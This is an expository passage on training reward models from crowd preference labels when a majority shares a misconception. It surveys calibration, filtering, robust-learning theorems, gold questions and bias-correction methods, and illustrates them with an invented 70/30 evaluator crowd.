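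A disagreement can involve both facts and values. A MultiPref user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer listed some, and the other said that physical discipline is never acceptable. Evaluators may disagree about whether it is wrong to hurt an animal, but also about whether hurting it changes its behaviour, which is a factual question. A developer could ask evaluators the two questions separately to find out where they disagree.

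### Serving several groups

When groups differ in values, developers can try to serve all of them. A maximin rule chooses the model whose answers give the least satisfied group the highest average reward:

maximise, over models, the minimum over groups g of the average of R_g

The following table applies the rule to two questions, using the same invented scores for both. One is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the other is who is president of South Africa.

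| Necklace reply | President reply | Score from the 70 | Score from the 30 | Crowd average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | "Jacob Zuma" | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Short | "Cyril Ramaphosa" | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Medium | "Sources differ" | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Maximising the crowd's average gives the 70 what they want in both cases. Maximin protects each group's satisfaction equally, so it chooses the medium-length reply about necklaces, which is a fair compromise. It also chooses the evasive reply about the president, even though one group is mistaken and the other is informed.

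Maximin also requires information that comparisons do not provide. Choices depend only on score differences, so adding five points to every score from the 30 would fit the data equally well. The lower scores would then be 7, 3 and 6, and maximin would choose the long reply. Before applying the rule, a developer has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups.

Halpern and colleagues propose pairwise calibration, which doesn't require grouping or identifying evaluators. It uses a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The set is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. If 66% of people choose one answer, functions with 66% of the weight should rank it higher. The method needs an estimate of this share, which is easiest to get when several people judge each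 pair.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, but the researchers prove that a small set can come close. If ε is the average squared difference between the two shares, the number of functions needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. Developers can then train one language model on each function. They can show users several answers or merge them into one, let each user pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights.

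For questions of taste, this preserves minority preferences that ordinary training would suppress, but on the president question it also preserves the misconception. If 66% of evaluators choose Zuma, a perfectly calibrated system that draws a model at random will name him about two times in three. That is better than naming him almost every time, but it can still be worse than the model before training. If users could pick a model, those who hold the misconception could choose one that confirms it.

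The researchers were concerned about extreme reward functions, so they also studied how to remove outliers. They measure how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person. In the example crowd, a function that is always right would disagree 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.8% for one that reflects the false belief. The function that is always right is therefore the more extreme of the two by this measure, though not extreme enough to be removed under the thresholds in their theorem.

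### Filters that remove dissenters

Before modelling groups, developers often remove evaluators whose labels look unreliable. If they mistake disagreement for carelessness, they remove the minority before anyone can find out what those evaluators think.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets that still included people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers, meaning evaluators who do not make a genuine effort. In the first, 123 people each judged all 350 items for harmful language, and 19 (15%) were spammers. In the second, 207 crowd-workers each answered all 16 questions about their work, and 40 (19%) were spammers.

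The team compared three common ways of scoring evaluators. MACE assumes that a person either gives the correct answer or follows a personal spamming habit, and estimates how often each happens. CrowdTruth rates people by how much they agree with others, adjusting for ambiguous items. The third method uses average agreement between pairs of people, measured by Cohen's kappa. For each method, they removed the lowest-scoring people first and checked how many were really spammers.

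On the language data, MACE and the kappa method identified spammers slightly better than the baseline of removing nobody, but only when they removed a small share of people, with the best results at 2% to 4%. On the crowd-work data, no method beat that baseline. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of people, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine evaluators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinions most.

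The filters did badly because they targeted the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers could not be told apart from genuine evaluators by their labels, and those who could tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always chooses the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a careful person with an unusual opinion does. In simulations, all three methods worked well against spammers who clicked at random, but only MACE worked against those who always gave the most common answer, and only on the language data.

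The evidence comes from two datasets, the only ones with the necessary records among the 22 that Fleisig and colleagues considered. The original classification of spammers may also contain mistakes. Both tasks asked for opinions or sensitive judgements, so such filters could still work better on factual questions where most people are right.

The researchers recommend combining labels with other evidence, such as the time a person spends on the task or their answers to test questions with clear, known answers. These questions can identify careless evaluators, but they can reveal a shared misconception only if some of them test for it.

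## How many trusted judgements does theory say are needed?

Trusted judgements can show which of the example crowd's two groups is right. Several theorems show how few are enough, mostly under much harsher assumptions than the example's.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) suppose that a fraction α of a dataset is sound, meaning that it is drawn independently from the source the developer wants to learn about. The rest can be anything, including random noise, biased data or data chosen by an opponent who has seen the sound data. The developer does not know which data points are sound.

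This covers a misled majority, because "anything" includes many people making the same mistake. If each evaluator's votes count as one data point, the example crowd has α = 0.3. The theory does not use the fact that the other 70 evaluators are usually right on ordinary items, so its guarantees would also hold if those 70 had conspired to deceive the developer.

### A short list instead of one answer

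When α is one half or less, no algorithm can always find a single good answer. Charikar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which half the points are sound and the other half look the same except that their average is far away, so either half could be the sound one. The two worlds of the example crowd pose the same problem, and with α = 0.3, as many as three groups of 30 could each look sound.

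In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, an algorithm must return at most m candidates, at least one of them accurate to within a chosen error. An algorithm can meet this standard even when most of the data is bad, because bad data that resembles the sound data shifts the result only slightly, and the algorithm can separate bad data that differs a lot into its own cluster.

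The simplest theorem is about averages. Suppose that each data point consists of d numbers and that the sound points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Given at least d/α points, the algorithm by Charikar and colleagues returns a list whose length is at most proportional to 1/α. With high probability, the distance from the true average to the nearest candidate is at most

constant × σ × √(ln(2/α) / α)

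Ignoring the constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified, the bound is 2.5σ for α = 0.3 and 23σ for α = 0.01. It does not depend on d. A single sound point with 10,000 numbers can typically lie 100σ from the average, so the best candidate can be far more accurate than any one data point. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Give every data point its own estimate. Choose the estimates so that each fits its own point well while all of them stay inside a small ellipse.
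2. For each point, check whether an average of the estimates from at least αn/2 points, where n is the total number, fits it nearly as well as its own estimate. If not, few others resemble it, so reduce its weight.
3. Repeat until the ellipse is small enough.
4. Cluster the estimates, run the procedure again on each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

Bad points can affect the sound points' estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and bad points that stretch it too far lose weight in the second step. Charikar and colleagues prove that the sound points keep at least half of their total weight throughout. In the example crowd, αn/2 is 15, so the 30 informed evaluators are numerous enough to avoid being eliminated.

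### Choosing from the list

In semi-verified learning, the developer also has a few verified data points, which are known to come from the sound source. Charikar and colleagues expect choosing among m candidates to take a number of verified points proportional to log m. The logarithm appears because each check can eliminate a share of the remaining wrong candidates. If every check eliminates half of them, ten checks are enough for a list of about a thousand.

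The number of checks needed in practice depends on how much the candidates differ. In the example crowd, the candidates are the two groups' sets of answers, which differ only on the misconception items. These items make up 20% of the total. If the developer picks items at random for a trusted source to judge, 14 judgements give a 95% chance of including at least one misconception item, and 21 give a 99% chance. If misconception items made up only 1% of the data, a 95% chance would take 299 judgements.

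A developer who has already grouped the evaluators can do better by getting trusted judgements on the disputed items. The two candidates give opposite answers on these items, so one correct judgement decides between them. If the trusted source is right only 90% of the time, the majority of three independent judgements picks the right candidate with 97% probability.

Verified points can identify the best candidate but cannot improve it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit when the sound data follow a normal distribution with the same known spread in every direction. Earlier methods for this case had an error proportional to at least √log(1/α), however much data they had. No method can do better if its list length is at most a fixed power of 1/α.

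Chen, Compton and colleagues proved that a longer list can contain a candidate with any chosen error ε, measured in standard deviations. The list's length L satisfies

ln L = constant × (ln(1/α))² / ε²

and no method can make it substantially shorter. Choosing from the list then takes a number of trusted points proportional to (ln L)/ε². With α = 0.3, ε = 0.5 and constants of 1, the list has about 330 candidates and 23 trusted points are enough. With ε = 0.1, the list has about 10⁶³ candidates and choosing from it takes about 14,500 trusted points.

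Averaging the trusted points alone would take about d/ε² of them, so the untrusted data helps only when d is larger than ln L (about 145 in the second case). The algorithm also needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with L. Even for a list of 330, this is far more than any real dataset contains. For now, the result mainly shows that the poor accuracy of earlier lists could be improved on.

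Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model is a form of logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Charikar and colleagues cannot use their clustering step for such problems, but they can still narrow the possible weights to a small ellipse, and a single verified point can then be enough to choose from it. However, their bound on the remaining loss is proportional to 1/√α, while a model that gives every choice a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69. They call the bound "essentially vacuous" for a simple classification task. It therefore offers little assurance about reward models, and theorems about the votes themselves are more informative.

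### A manager and a crowd

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Evaluators rate randomly assigned items from 0 to 1, and the manager also rates a few. At least a fraction α of the evaluators agree with the manager on average and make independent errors. The others may collude and may know how the reliable evaluators behave.

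The theorem has two more quantities. β is the fraction of items that the manager wants to select, and ε is how far the selection's average quality may fall below that of the truly best items. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the method succeeds with 99% probability if

- the manager rates 1/(βε²) items
- each evaluator rates 1/(βα³ε⁴) items.

A developer can apply this to pairs of answers by putting each pair in random order and giving it a quality of 1 if the first answer is right and 0 otherwise. The task is then to find the half of the pairs in which the first answer is right, so β = 0.5, and ε is the share of pairs that the method may get wrong.

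| α | ε | Ratings by the manager | Ratings by each evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 46,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 200 | 741,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 800 | 11.9 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 million |

Neither number grows with the size of the collection, as long as there are as many evaluators as items. The manager's 200 ratings would be enough for a million pairs or a billion. Including the logarithmic factor raises the 200 to about 840, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant.

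The obstacle is the number of ratings each evaluator must give. If there are more items than evaluators, this number grows in proportion, so each item still receives the same number of ratings on average. At α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires an average of 741,000 ratings per pair, whereas MultiPref has four and most of InstructGPT's comparisons have one. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover datasets like these, though the method might still work on them.

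Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's workload is close to the minimum, because when α is no larger than β, every method needs a number of ratings at least proportional to 1/(βε²). But they think the evaluators' workload could be much lower, and hope it can be made proportional to log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²). That would reduce 741,000 to about 400, but they have not proved it is possible.

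In the example crowd, 14 random judgements can be enough to decide between the candidates, far fewer than even 200 ratings. The lower figure depends on knowing that there are only two candidates, that they differ on a fifth of the items, and that the trusted source is never wrong. The theorem requires more ratings because it assumes none of these things.

The method assumes that sound evaluators form a group of at least αn people who rank items alike. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the manager could check each group's choices on a few random items and keep the best group. But in a large collection, two evaluators will rarely have rated the same items. The method therefore estimates which items each evaluator would put in their top fraction β if they rated everything. It limits how many different patterns these selections can follow, so it can fill gaps in one evaluator's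 ratings using those of similar evaluators. It then scores each evaluator's estimated selection against the manager's ratings, averages the αn best and turns the average into a final selection.

The manager's ratings are necessary when α is below one half, because opponents could rate just as the sound evaluators do but with the items shuffled, so that one item gets the ratings another deserves.

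Sound evaluators can be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. But random mistakes weaken the guarantee. If sound evaluators are right 90% of the time, as the 30 are, the general version of the theorem allows a total error of up to 2.25ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 22.5%, worse than the 20% error rate of a simple majority vote in the example crowd. Improvement is guaranteed only if ε is below about 0.09.

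### When very few evaluators are sound

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, examined how small α can be. Each evaluator gives yes-or-no answers about r randomly chosen items, and sound evaluators err independently with probability p. A fixed number of trusted answers is enough to recover nearly all the right answers, however many items there are, if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

The table shows the smallest share of sound evaluators that the theorem can tolerate.

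| Items per evaluator (r) | Sound evaluators never err | They err 10% of the time | They err 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 36% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The 30 informed evaluators in the example crowd err 10% of the time, so they fall just short of the threshold if everyone judges two items and easily pass it if everyone judges three.

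The formula comes from counting the 2^r ways to answer r yes-or-no questions. A sound evaluator gets all r right with probability (1 − p)^r. If α(1 − p)^r is greater than 1/2^r, the fully correct set of answers is more common than it would be if everyone guessed, whatever the other evaluators do. At or below that threshold, the others can choose their answers so that every combination is equally common, and the data contains no information.

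For every set of r items, the algorithm rules out each combination of answers that is no more common than guessing would make it. This always keeps the right combination and removes at least one wrong one. With r = 2, it produces rules such as "if the first statement is true, so is the second". For each item, one of the two possible answers, the informative one, would settle at least half of the other items through such rules. The algorithm first assumes that every item has its other answer and checks this on a random sample of trusted answers. If they all agree, the assumption is right for nearly all items. If one disagrees, that item has its informative answer, which settles at least half of the rest. The algorithm then repeats the process on the items that are still unsettled.

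The method needs many evaluators because it must have enough of them for every possible set of r items. With n items, the number of evaluators must grow roughly as n^r, so 1,000 items with three per evaluator would take about a billion people. Far fewer trusted answers are needed. For r = 3, an error rate of 10% and a 99% chance of success, the fast algorithm needs about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and a much slower method needs about 115. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method could keep the low threshold with far fewer evaluators.

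Their main example is about taste. A company has a large survey of customers' opinions on products and wants to know what students think, but the survey did not record which customers were students. The company can recover students' opinions on nearly all the products by asking a few students about some of them. "Sound" in these theorems thus means agreeing with the trusted source, whether that source supplies facts or preferences.

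### Using trusted labels to remove evaluators

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted labels to remove unreliable evaluators while training a classifier. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the classifier is very likely to have a low error rate.

The algorithm asks many evaluators about the same item and accepts the majority's answer only if the majority is very large. If 30% of evaluators are sound (α = 0.3) and they make almost no errors, the required majority is about 93%. The other 70% cannot reach that without sound evaluators, so the accepted answer is very likely to be right. If the majority is smaller, the algorithm asks the trusted source, removes everyone who gave the wrong answer and starts again. Evaluators who try to mislead the algorithm therefore risk removal whenever they answer incorrectly.

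On a misconception item in the example crowd, a single trusted label would remove about 63 of the 70 evaluators who hold the false belief and 3 of the 30 who do not. The informed evaluators would then outnumber those who hold the false belief by about 27 to 7. In general, when sound evaluators almost never err, the number of trusted labels needed grows only in proportion to 1/α. It does not depend on the number of items or on how accurate the classifier has to be.

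However, the guarantee holds only if the sound evaluators' error rate on every item is below α/16, or about 1.9% for α = 0.3. Otherwise, the algorithm may remove so many of them for their mistakes that their share of the crowd stops growing. The 30 informed evaluators err 10% of the time, so the guarantee does not cover the example crowd, although one well-placed label would work there.

The algorithm also needs many votes per item: by the formula, more than 100 at α = 0.3 for a batch of 10,000 items with a 1% allowance for failure. Zeng and Shen's second version uses fewer labels. It mostly asks evaluators which of two items is more likely to belong to a category, such as which of two patients is more likely to need intensive care. The algorithm sorts the items by these comparisons and then needs labels for only a few of them.

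### Does preference data fit the theory?

The theorems rely on sound evaluators who closely agree, but InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Even if every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each contractor would have been wrong about 16% of the time, far above the limit that Zeng and Shen set for any minority. Differences in taste can also split the informed evaluators into two groups, and the trusted source may match only one of them.

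The share of sound evaluators also shrinks when the data covers several subjects. If three unrelated misconceptions each mislead 70% of evaluators, only 2.7% of evaluators hold none of them. Using α = 0.027 instead of 0.3 in the theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues multiplies each evaluator's workload by almost 1,400. A developer could keep α at 0.3 by treating each subject separately, but would then need new trusted judgements for each subject.

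Most of the algorithms also take α as an input, which a developer cannot determine from the votes. Setting it too high can invalidate the guarantee, while setting it too low is safer but lengthens the list of candidates and requires more data.

Methods that use only votes also need evaluators to judge overlapping sets of items. Reward models don't need this overlap, but the theorems guarantee little about them. Developers who combine trusted and untrusted data therefore rely mainly on tests.

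Finally, the trusted judgements must be right, at least on average. Zeng and Shen assume a source that never errs. Steinhardt and colleagues allow random errors in the manager's ratings, because these cancel over enough ratings, but the ratings must not lean towards the wrong answer. If the manager of the example crowd also held the false belief, the manager's ratings would match those of the 70, and the method would select their answers.

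## How are trusted judgements combined with large untrusted datasets?

Suppose untrusted evaluators have compared 10,000 pairs of answers, one from an old model and one from a new model. An expert has compared 25 such pairs. A label is 1 if the evaluator finds the new model's answer more accurate, and 0 otherwise. The new model's answer is more accurate in 50% of pairs, but a misconception leads the untrusted evaluators to favour it in 80%, so their labels have a bias of 0.3. If the developer pools all the labels, the expert's 25 make up 0.25% of the total, and the estimate of how often the new model is more accurate is still almost exactly 80%.

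### How much should a trusted label count?

Let w be the weight on the average of the n trusted labels, which leaves 1 − w for the average of the N untrusted ones. Let b be the bias and σ² the variance of a single label. The variance is 0.25 when both labels are equally likely, and using that value for both sources makes practically no difference here. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is

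error² = w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² (σ²/N + b²)

Collecting more untrusted labels shrinks σ²/N but leaves b² unchanged. The error is lowest where the slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (σ²/N + b²) / (σ²/n + σ²/N + b²)

With a bias of 0.3, the weight is 0.090025 / 0.100025, or about 90%. The table shows how the weight depends on the bias, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of each approach.

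| Bias of untrusted labels | Best weight on the 25 trusted labels | Error if pooled | Error of trusted labels alone | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.299 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

A biased dataset of any size is worth at most σ²/b² trusted labels. The 10,000 labels are therefore worth fewer than three trusted labels in the first row of the table, where the bias is 0.3, and at most 100 in the second, where it is 0.05.

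The formula requires the bias, which the developer rarely knows. The difference between the two averages gives an estimate, but with 25 trusted labels its standard error is 0.1. A bias of 0.3 would usually be noticeable at that precision, but a bias of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half of the smaller bias, would take about 400 trusted labels.

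Training can use the same weights by multiplying the loss on each trusted label. To give 25 trusted labels 90% of the total weight, each must count 3,601 times as much as an untrusted one. At that weight, a large reward model could easily memorise the 25 comparisons without learning anything that carries over to other answers.

Using a single weight also assumes that the bias is uniform, but in the example crowd the share of correct votes is 66 percentage points too low on misconception items and 10 points too low on ordinary ones. Most practical methods try to find where the untrusted labels are wrong, or who gives the wrong ones.

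### Gold questions

Developers can measure evaluators' accuracy with gold questions, which are items that already have trusted answers. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a version of this to hire contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, aiming for about 75% agreement. A candidate who shared one of the researchers' misconceptions would have scored higher for it.

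In the example crowd, people who hold the false belief are right on 74% of all items and informed people on 90%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of random gold questions that each person has to answer:

questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.74)² ≈ 87

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good evaluators and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Everyone can answer the same 87 questions, so the trusted source needs to label only 87 items, however large the crowd is.

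Gold questions about the misconception are far more efficient. If a developer gives each person three of them and sorts people by whether they get at least two right, about 97% are placed in the correct group. Ordinary questions would not separate the groups at all, so a developer who picks gold questions because their answers are obvious may end up with a test that everybody passes.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of a careless evaluator. In the first, the evaluator labels some pairs at random. In the second, the evaluator follows the scaled Bradley–Terry model with a multiplier below 1 and makes few extra mistakes on obvious pairs. Obvious gold questions therefore do little to detect the second kind of carelessness, while close ones have less certain answers.

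An expert can inspect a sample of each person's ordinary work instead of setting gold questions. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels the expert would need to inspect in four preference datasets. In three of them, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 labels per evaluator to tell a fully attentive person from a less attentive one reasonably well, because most pairs were close calls. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that means rechecking a few hundred every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

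They recommend showing evaluators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match. If someone pays attention to a share η of items and still wavers slightly on those, by an amount δ, the chance of a match is

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This method needs no expert and doesn't penalise people for unusual tastes. But it measures only how firmly people hold their answers, so a person who wrongly but firmly believes that Jacob Zuma is president of South Africa will choose him both times and pass.

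### Estimating the error rates

A trusted subset can also show how the untrusted labels go wrong, so that training can allow for it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, gold loss correction, in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data to predict which label an untrusted evaluator would give.
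2. Run this model on the trusted items. For each right answer, average the predicted probabilities of every label. The result is a table C of error rates, like the one that Dawid and Skene estimated for each evaluator.
3. Train a new model to predict the right answer. On trusted items, compare its predictions with the trusted labels directly. On untrusted items, pass its predictions through C first, and compare the result with the untrusted labels.

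For a comparison with two answers, let f be the new model's probability that A is right. If untrusted evaluators are right at a rate a whichever answer is correct, the third step fits

P(evaluator picks A) = a f + (1 − a)(1 − f)

The new model can thus assign a probability near 1 to an answer that only some evaluators chose. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues on image and text classification, with several kinds and strengths of label error, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones. The second step uses trusted items efficiently because each contributes a predicted probability instead of one noisy vote.

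The method assumes that the error rate depends only on the right answer, not on the item. The example crowd violates this assumption, so the correction makes the error worse. Over all items, its members are right 78.8% of the time, so a = 0.788. On misconception items, 34% of votes favour the right answer, and ordinary training would give that answer a probability of 34%. With the correction, the probability is f, and solving 0.788f + 0.212(1 − f) = 0.34 gives f = 0.22. The probability falls because the correction treats some of the votes for the right answer as random slips and discounts them.

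If the developer estimates a separate error rate for misconception items, a is 0.34 and the same equation gives f = 1, so the correction reverses the majority. This requires the developer to know which items involve the misconception and to have trusted labels for some of them. Grouping evaluators by their votes can identify these items. If the crowd were split evenly, a would be 0.5, and no correction could recover anything from its labels.

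### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference needs no model of the errors at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in a paper of that name, mainly for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions, but it works in the same way for untrusted human labels. The trusted source labels a random sample of items that also have untrusted labels. The estimate is

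estimate = average untrusted label on all N items + average of (trusted label − untrusted label) on the n sampled items

The second average measures the bias and removes it. For the two models compared earlier, the estimate would be 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, subject to sampling error. When N is large, the standard error is approximately √(Var(trusted − untrusted) / n).

If the untrusted labels differ from the trusted ones on 30% of items, always in the new model's favour, the variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and 25 trusted labels give a standard error of 0.092. If they differ on 5% of items, again in one direction, the standard error is 0.044. Both standard errors are about as low as those at the best weight, which the developer could find only by knowing the bias.

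The gain depends on the two sources agreeing on most individual items. If they disagreed on half of them, equally often in each direction, the untrusted labels would be unbiased on average, but the standard error would be 0.14, compared with 0.10 from the trusted labels alone. A later version, *PPI++*, multiplies the untrusted terms by a factor estimated from the data. The factor falls towards zero when the untrusted labels are uninformative.

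Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to data from astronomy, genomics, ecology and other fields, where it gave narrower confidence intervals than the trusted labels alone. It suits evaluation tasks such as estimating how often a model's answers are accurate. But it corrects an average rather than individual labels, so a developer who learns that evaluators approve 30% too many answers still doesn't know which approvals are wrong. The trusted items must also be a random sample of the full dataset, or the bias measured on them may not match the bias in the rest.

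### A trusted validation set

Developers often hold back some trusted labels to choose between versions of a model, as Czempin and colleagues did. *DORM* (2025) goes further by using a validation set to weight each comparison in the training data. The initial weights depend on how uncertain the model is and how much its predictions disagree. The method then solves two nested problems, training a reward model on the weighted comparisons and adjusting the weights so that the trained model does better on the validation set. Broadly, a comparison gains weight if learning from it improves the validation score.

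A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons reached 90.5% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, matching models trained on much larger datasets. Language models trained with this reward model won 61.2% of comparisons against baseline methods. Selective weighting can therefore reduce the amount of data needed. Whether it would remove a misconception depends on the validation labels, because the procedure gives more weight to data that agrees with them.

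A validation set can also miss a rare misconception. If it has 500 random items and the misconception affects 1% of them, a model that learns the correct answers to those items gains one percentage point of accuracy, which is less than the score's standard error of 1.3 points at 90% accuracy.

Some developers use a small labelled set to produce more labels. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) kept up to 10% of the original labels in several preference datasets and replaced the rest with labels from a statistical model that combined simple rules, such as choosing the longer answer or the one with more numbers. On an Anthropic dataset, each rule matched the evaluators' choice only 52% to 60% of the time, and the added labels helped mainly when the original set was small.

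The small set here consisted of ordinary preference labels, so the rules copied evaluators' habits, including any bad ones. One pattern Hauptvogel and colleagues considered was that rejected answers might express uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues found that confident wording hides factual errors, and a rule that penalised uncertainty would spread the preference for such wording across thousands of new labels.

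### Which items to check

Trusted labels go furthest on the items that divide the example crowd's two groups. Suppose that an independent source is right 90% of the time and sides with the 30 on three such items. Each label is nine times as likely if the 30 are right as if the 70 are, so together they give odds of

9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1

This assumes that the developer initially considered both groups equally likely to be right. A developer who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the majority would end with odds of 81 to 1 against it.

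Checking only disputed items misses any error that all evaluators make, because nobody disputes it. Some of the trusted judgements should therefore go to random items on which evaluators agree. If a universal misconception affects 5% of these items, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one affected item.

Prediction-powered inference also needs random sampling, or at least known chances of selection. A developer who checks 50% of disputed items and 1% of the others can still get an unbiased estimate by dividing each correction by the item's chance of selection. Without this weighting, the majority in the example crowd would appear to be wrong about almost everything.

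### Whom to ask

Expert time costs more than ordinary evaluators' time, and an expert in one subject may know little about another. To study this expertise problem, Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each with a speciality. A teacher's rationality β, which multiplies the score difference as in the scaled Bradley–Terry model, was highest for clips of robot behaviour within the teacher's speciality and fell towards zero for clips further from it.

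They trained PEBBLE, the robot-learning algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues also used, using different rules for choosing teachers and pairs of clips. The table shows the average final reward over five runs on two tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk.

| Teacher | Pairs of clips | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward networks disagree | 396 | 259 |
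| Most expert | Reward networks disagree | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert | Clips are similar | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert | Mixture of both rules | 794 | 939 |

Asking the most expert teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The improvement in pole balancing is less certain, since results varied by more than 300 points between runs. Choosing similar clips makes it more likely that both fall within one teacher's speciality, but such pairs can be uninformative, which may explain the lower score on pole balancing. The algorithm was given every teacher's expertise in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

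It can be better to ask a less reliable person than the most reliable one. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that a perfectly rational teacher always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A less rational teacher, with β = 1, picks it 62% of the time if the scores differ by 0.5 and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. How often this teacher makes mistakes therefore indicates how much better the option is.

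Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Before each question, it works out how either answer from each teacher would change the distribution, then asks the teacher whose answer is expected to leave the least error. In a simulated restaurant-recommendation task with 21 teachers, this method learned more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher. It started with highly rational teachers, to find out which features were good or bad, and moved to less rational ones to find out how good or bad those features were.

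*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the cost of asking. In its model, called a hidden utility bandit, the system at each step either acts and receives an item whose value it can't see, or pays a teacher's fee to learn which of two items that teacher prefers. A planning algorithm simulates possible future steps and picks the option with the highest expected value, including the value of what the system would learn.

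In one test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were most relevant. One professor guessed, one was barely better than guessing and one was almost always right. Across 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs each, actively choosing whom to ask and when earned more reward than gathering opinions for a fixed period and then acting on them. The fixed-period method is closer to how most developers use preference data. When the system could choose when to ask but not whom, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

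Another experiment simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial, with medical tests as the teachers. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62, and the more expensive tests were more accurate. Active selection found the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at random without testing earned slightly more reward because it avoided the fees, but it never showed which vaccine worked.

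Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a teacher's β from the frequency P with which that teacher prefers the worse of two items:

estimated β = ln(1/P − 1)

A teacher who chooses the worse of two items 10% of the time has an estimated β of 2.2, if the difference between the items is counted as one unit. Calculating this requires knowing which item is worse, so it depends on at least one trusted judgement. If the developer is wrong about which item is worse, the same teacher appears to choose the worse item 90% of the time, and the estimate is −2.2.

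All three studies use simulated teachers who at worst answer at random, and none tests a shared misconception. Barnett and colleagues state that their model leaves out systematic biases. On a misconception item, the model would treat the 70 evaluators' 90% support for the false answer as evidence that this answer is much better. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality could correlate with education or cultural background, so that the system asks some groups less often and loses their perspective.

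### Adjusting for hard comparisons

Evaluators can also be less reliable on some comparisons than on others, for example when an answer is too long to check in the time available. *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) builds this variation into reward models. An earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model by how well an evaluator's choice is expected to match their true preference. In a setting where people were likely to judge badly, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than standard ones did.

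The scaled Bradley–Terry model shows why this might happen. Suppose a reward model learns a single bonus for correct answers and applies it to every item. It learns a bonus of 1.31 when trained on the example crowd's labels with β = 1 for every item. If the developer sets β to 0.1 on misconception items, those labels have much less influence and the bonus rises to 2.14, close to the 2.20 it would learn from ordinary items alone.

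But if the reward model can score misconception items separately, lowering β makes the error larger. At β = 0.1, the fit requires σ(0.1 × d) = 0.34, so the gap d is −6.6, compared with −0.66 at β = 1. A low β implies that evaluators would split almost evenly unless the difference were very large, so a 66% majority is fitted as a large difference. Lowering β helps only if the reward model can learn about those items from another source. Otherwise, the developer needs trusted labels for them or should leave them out of training.

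### What if the trusted source is wrong?

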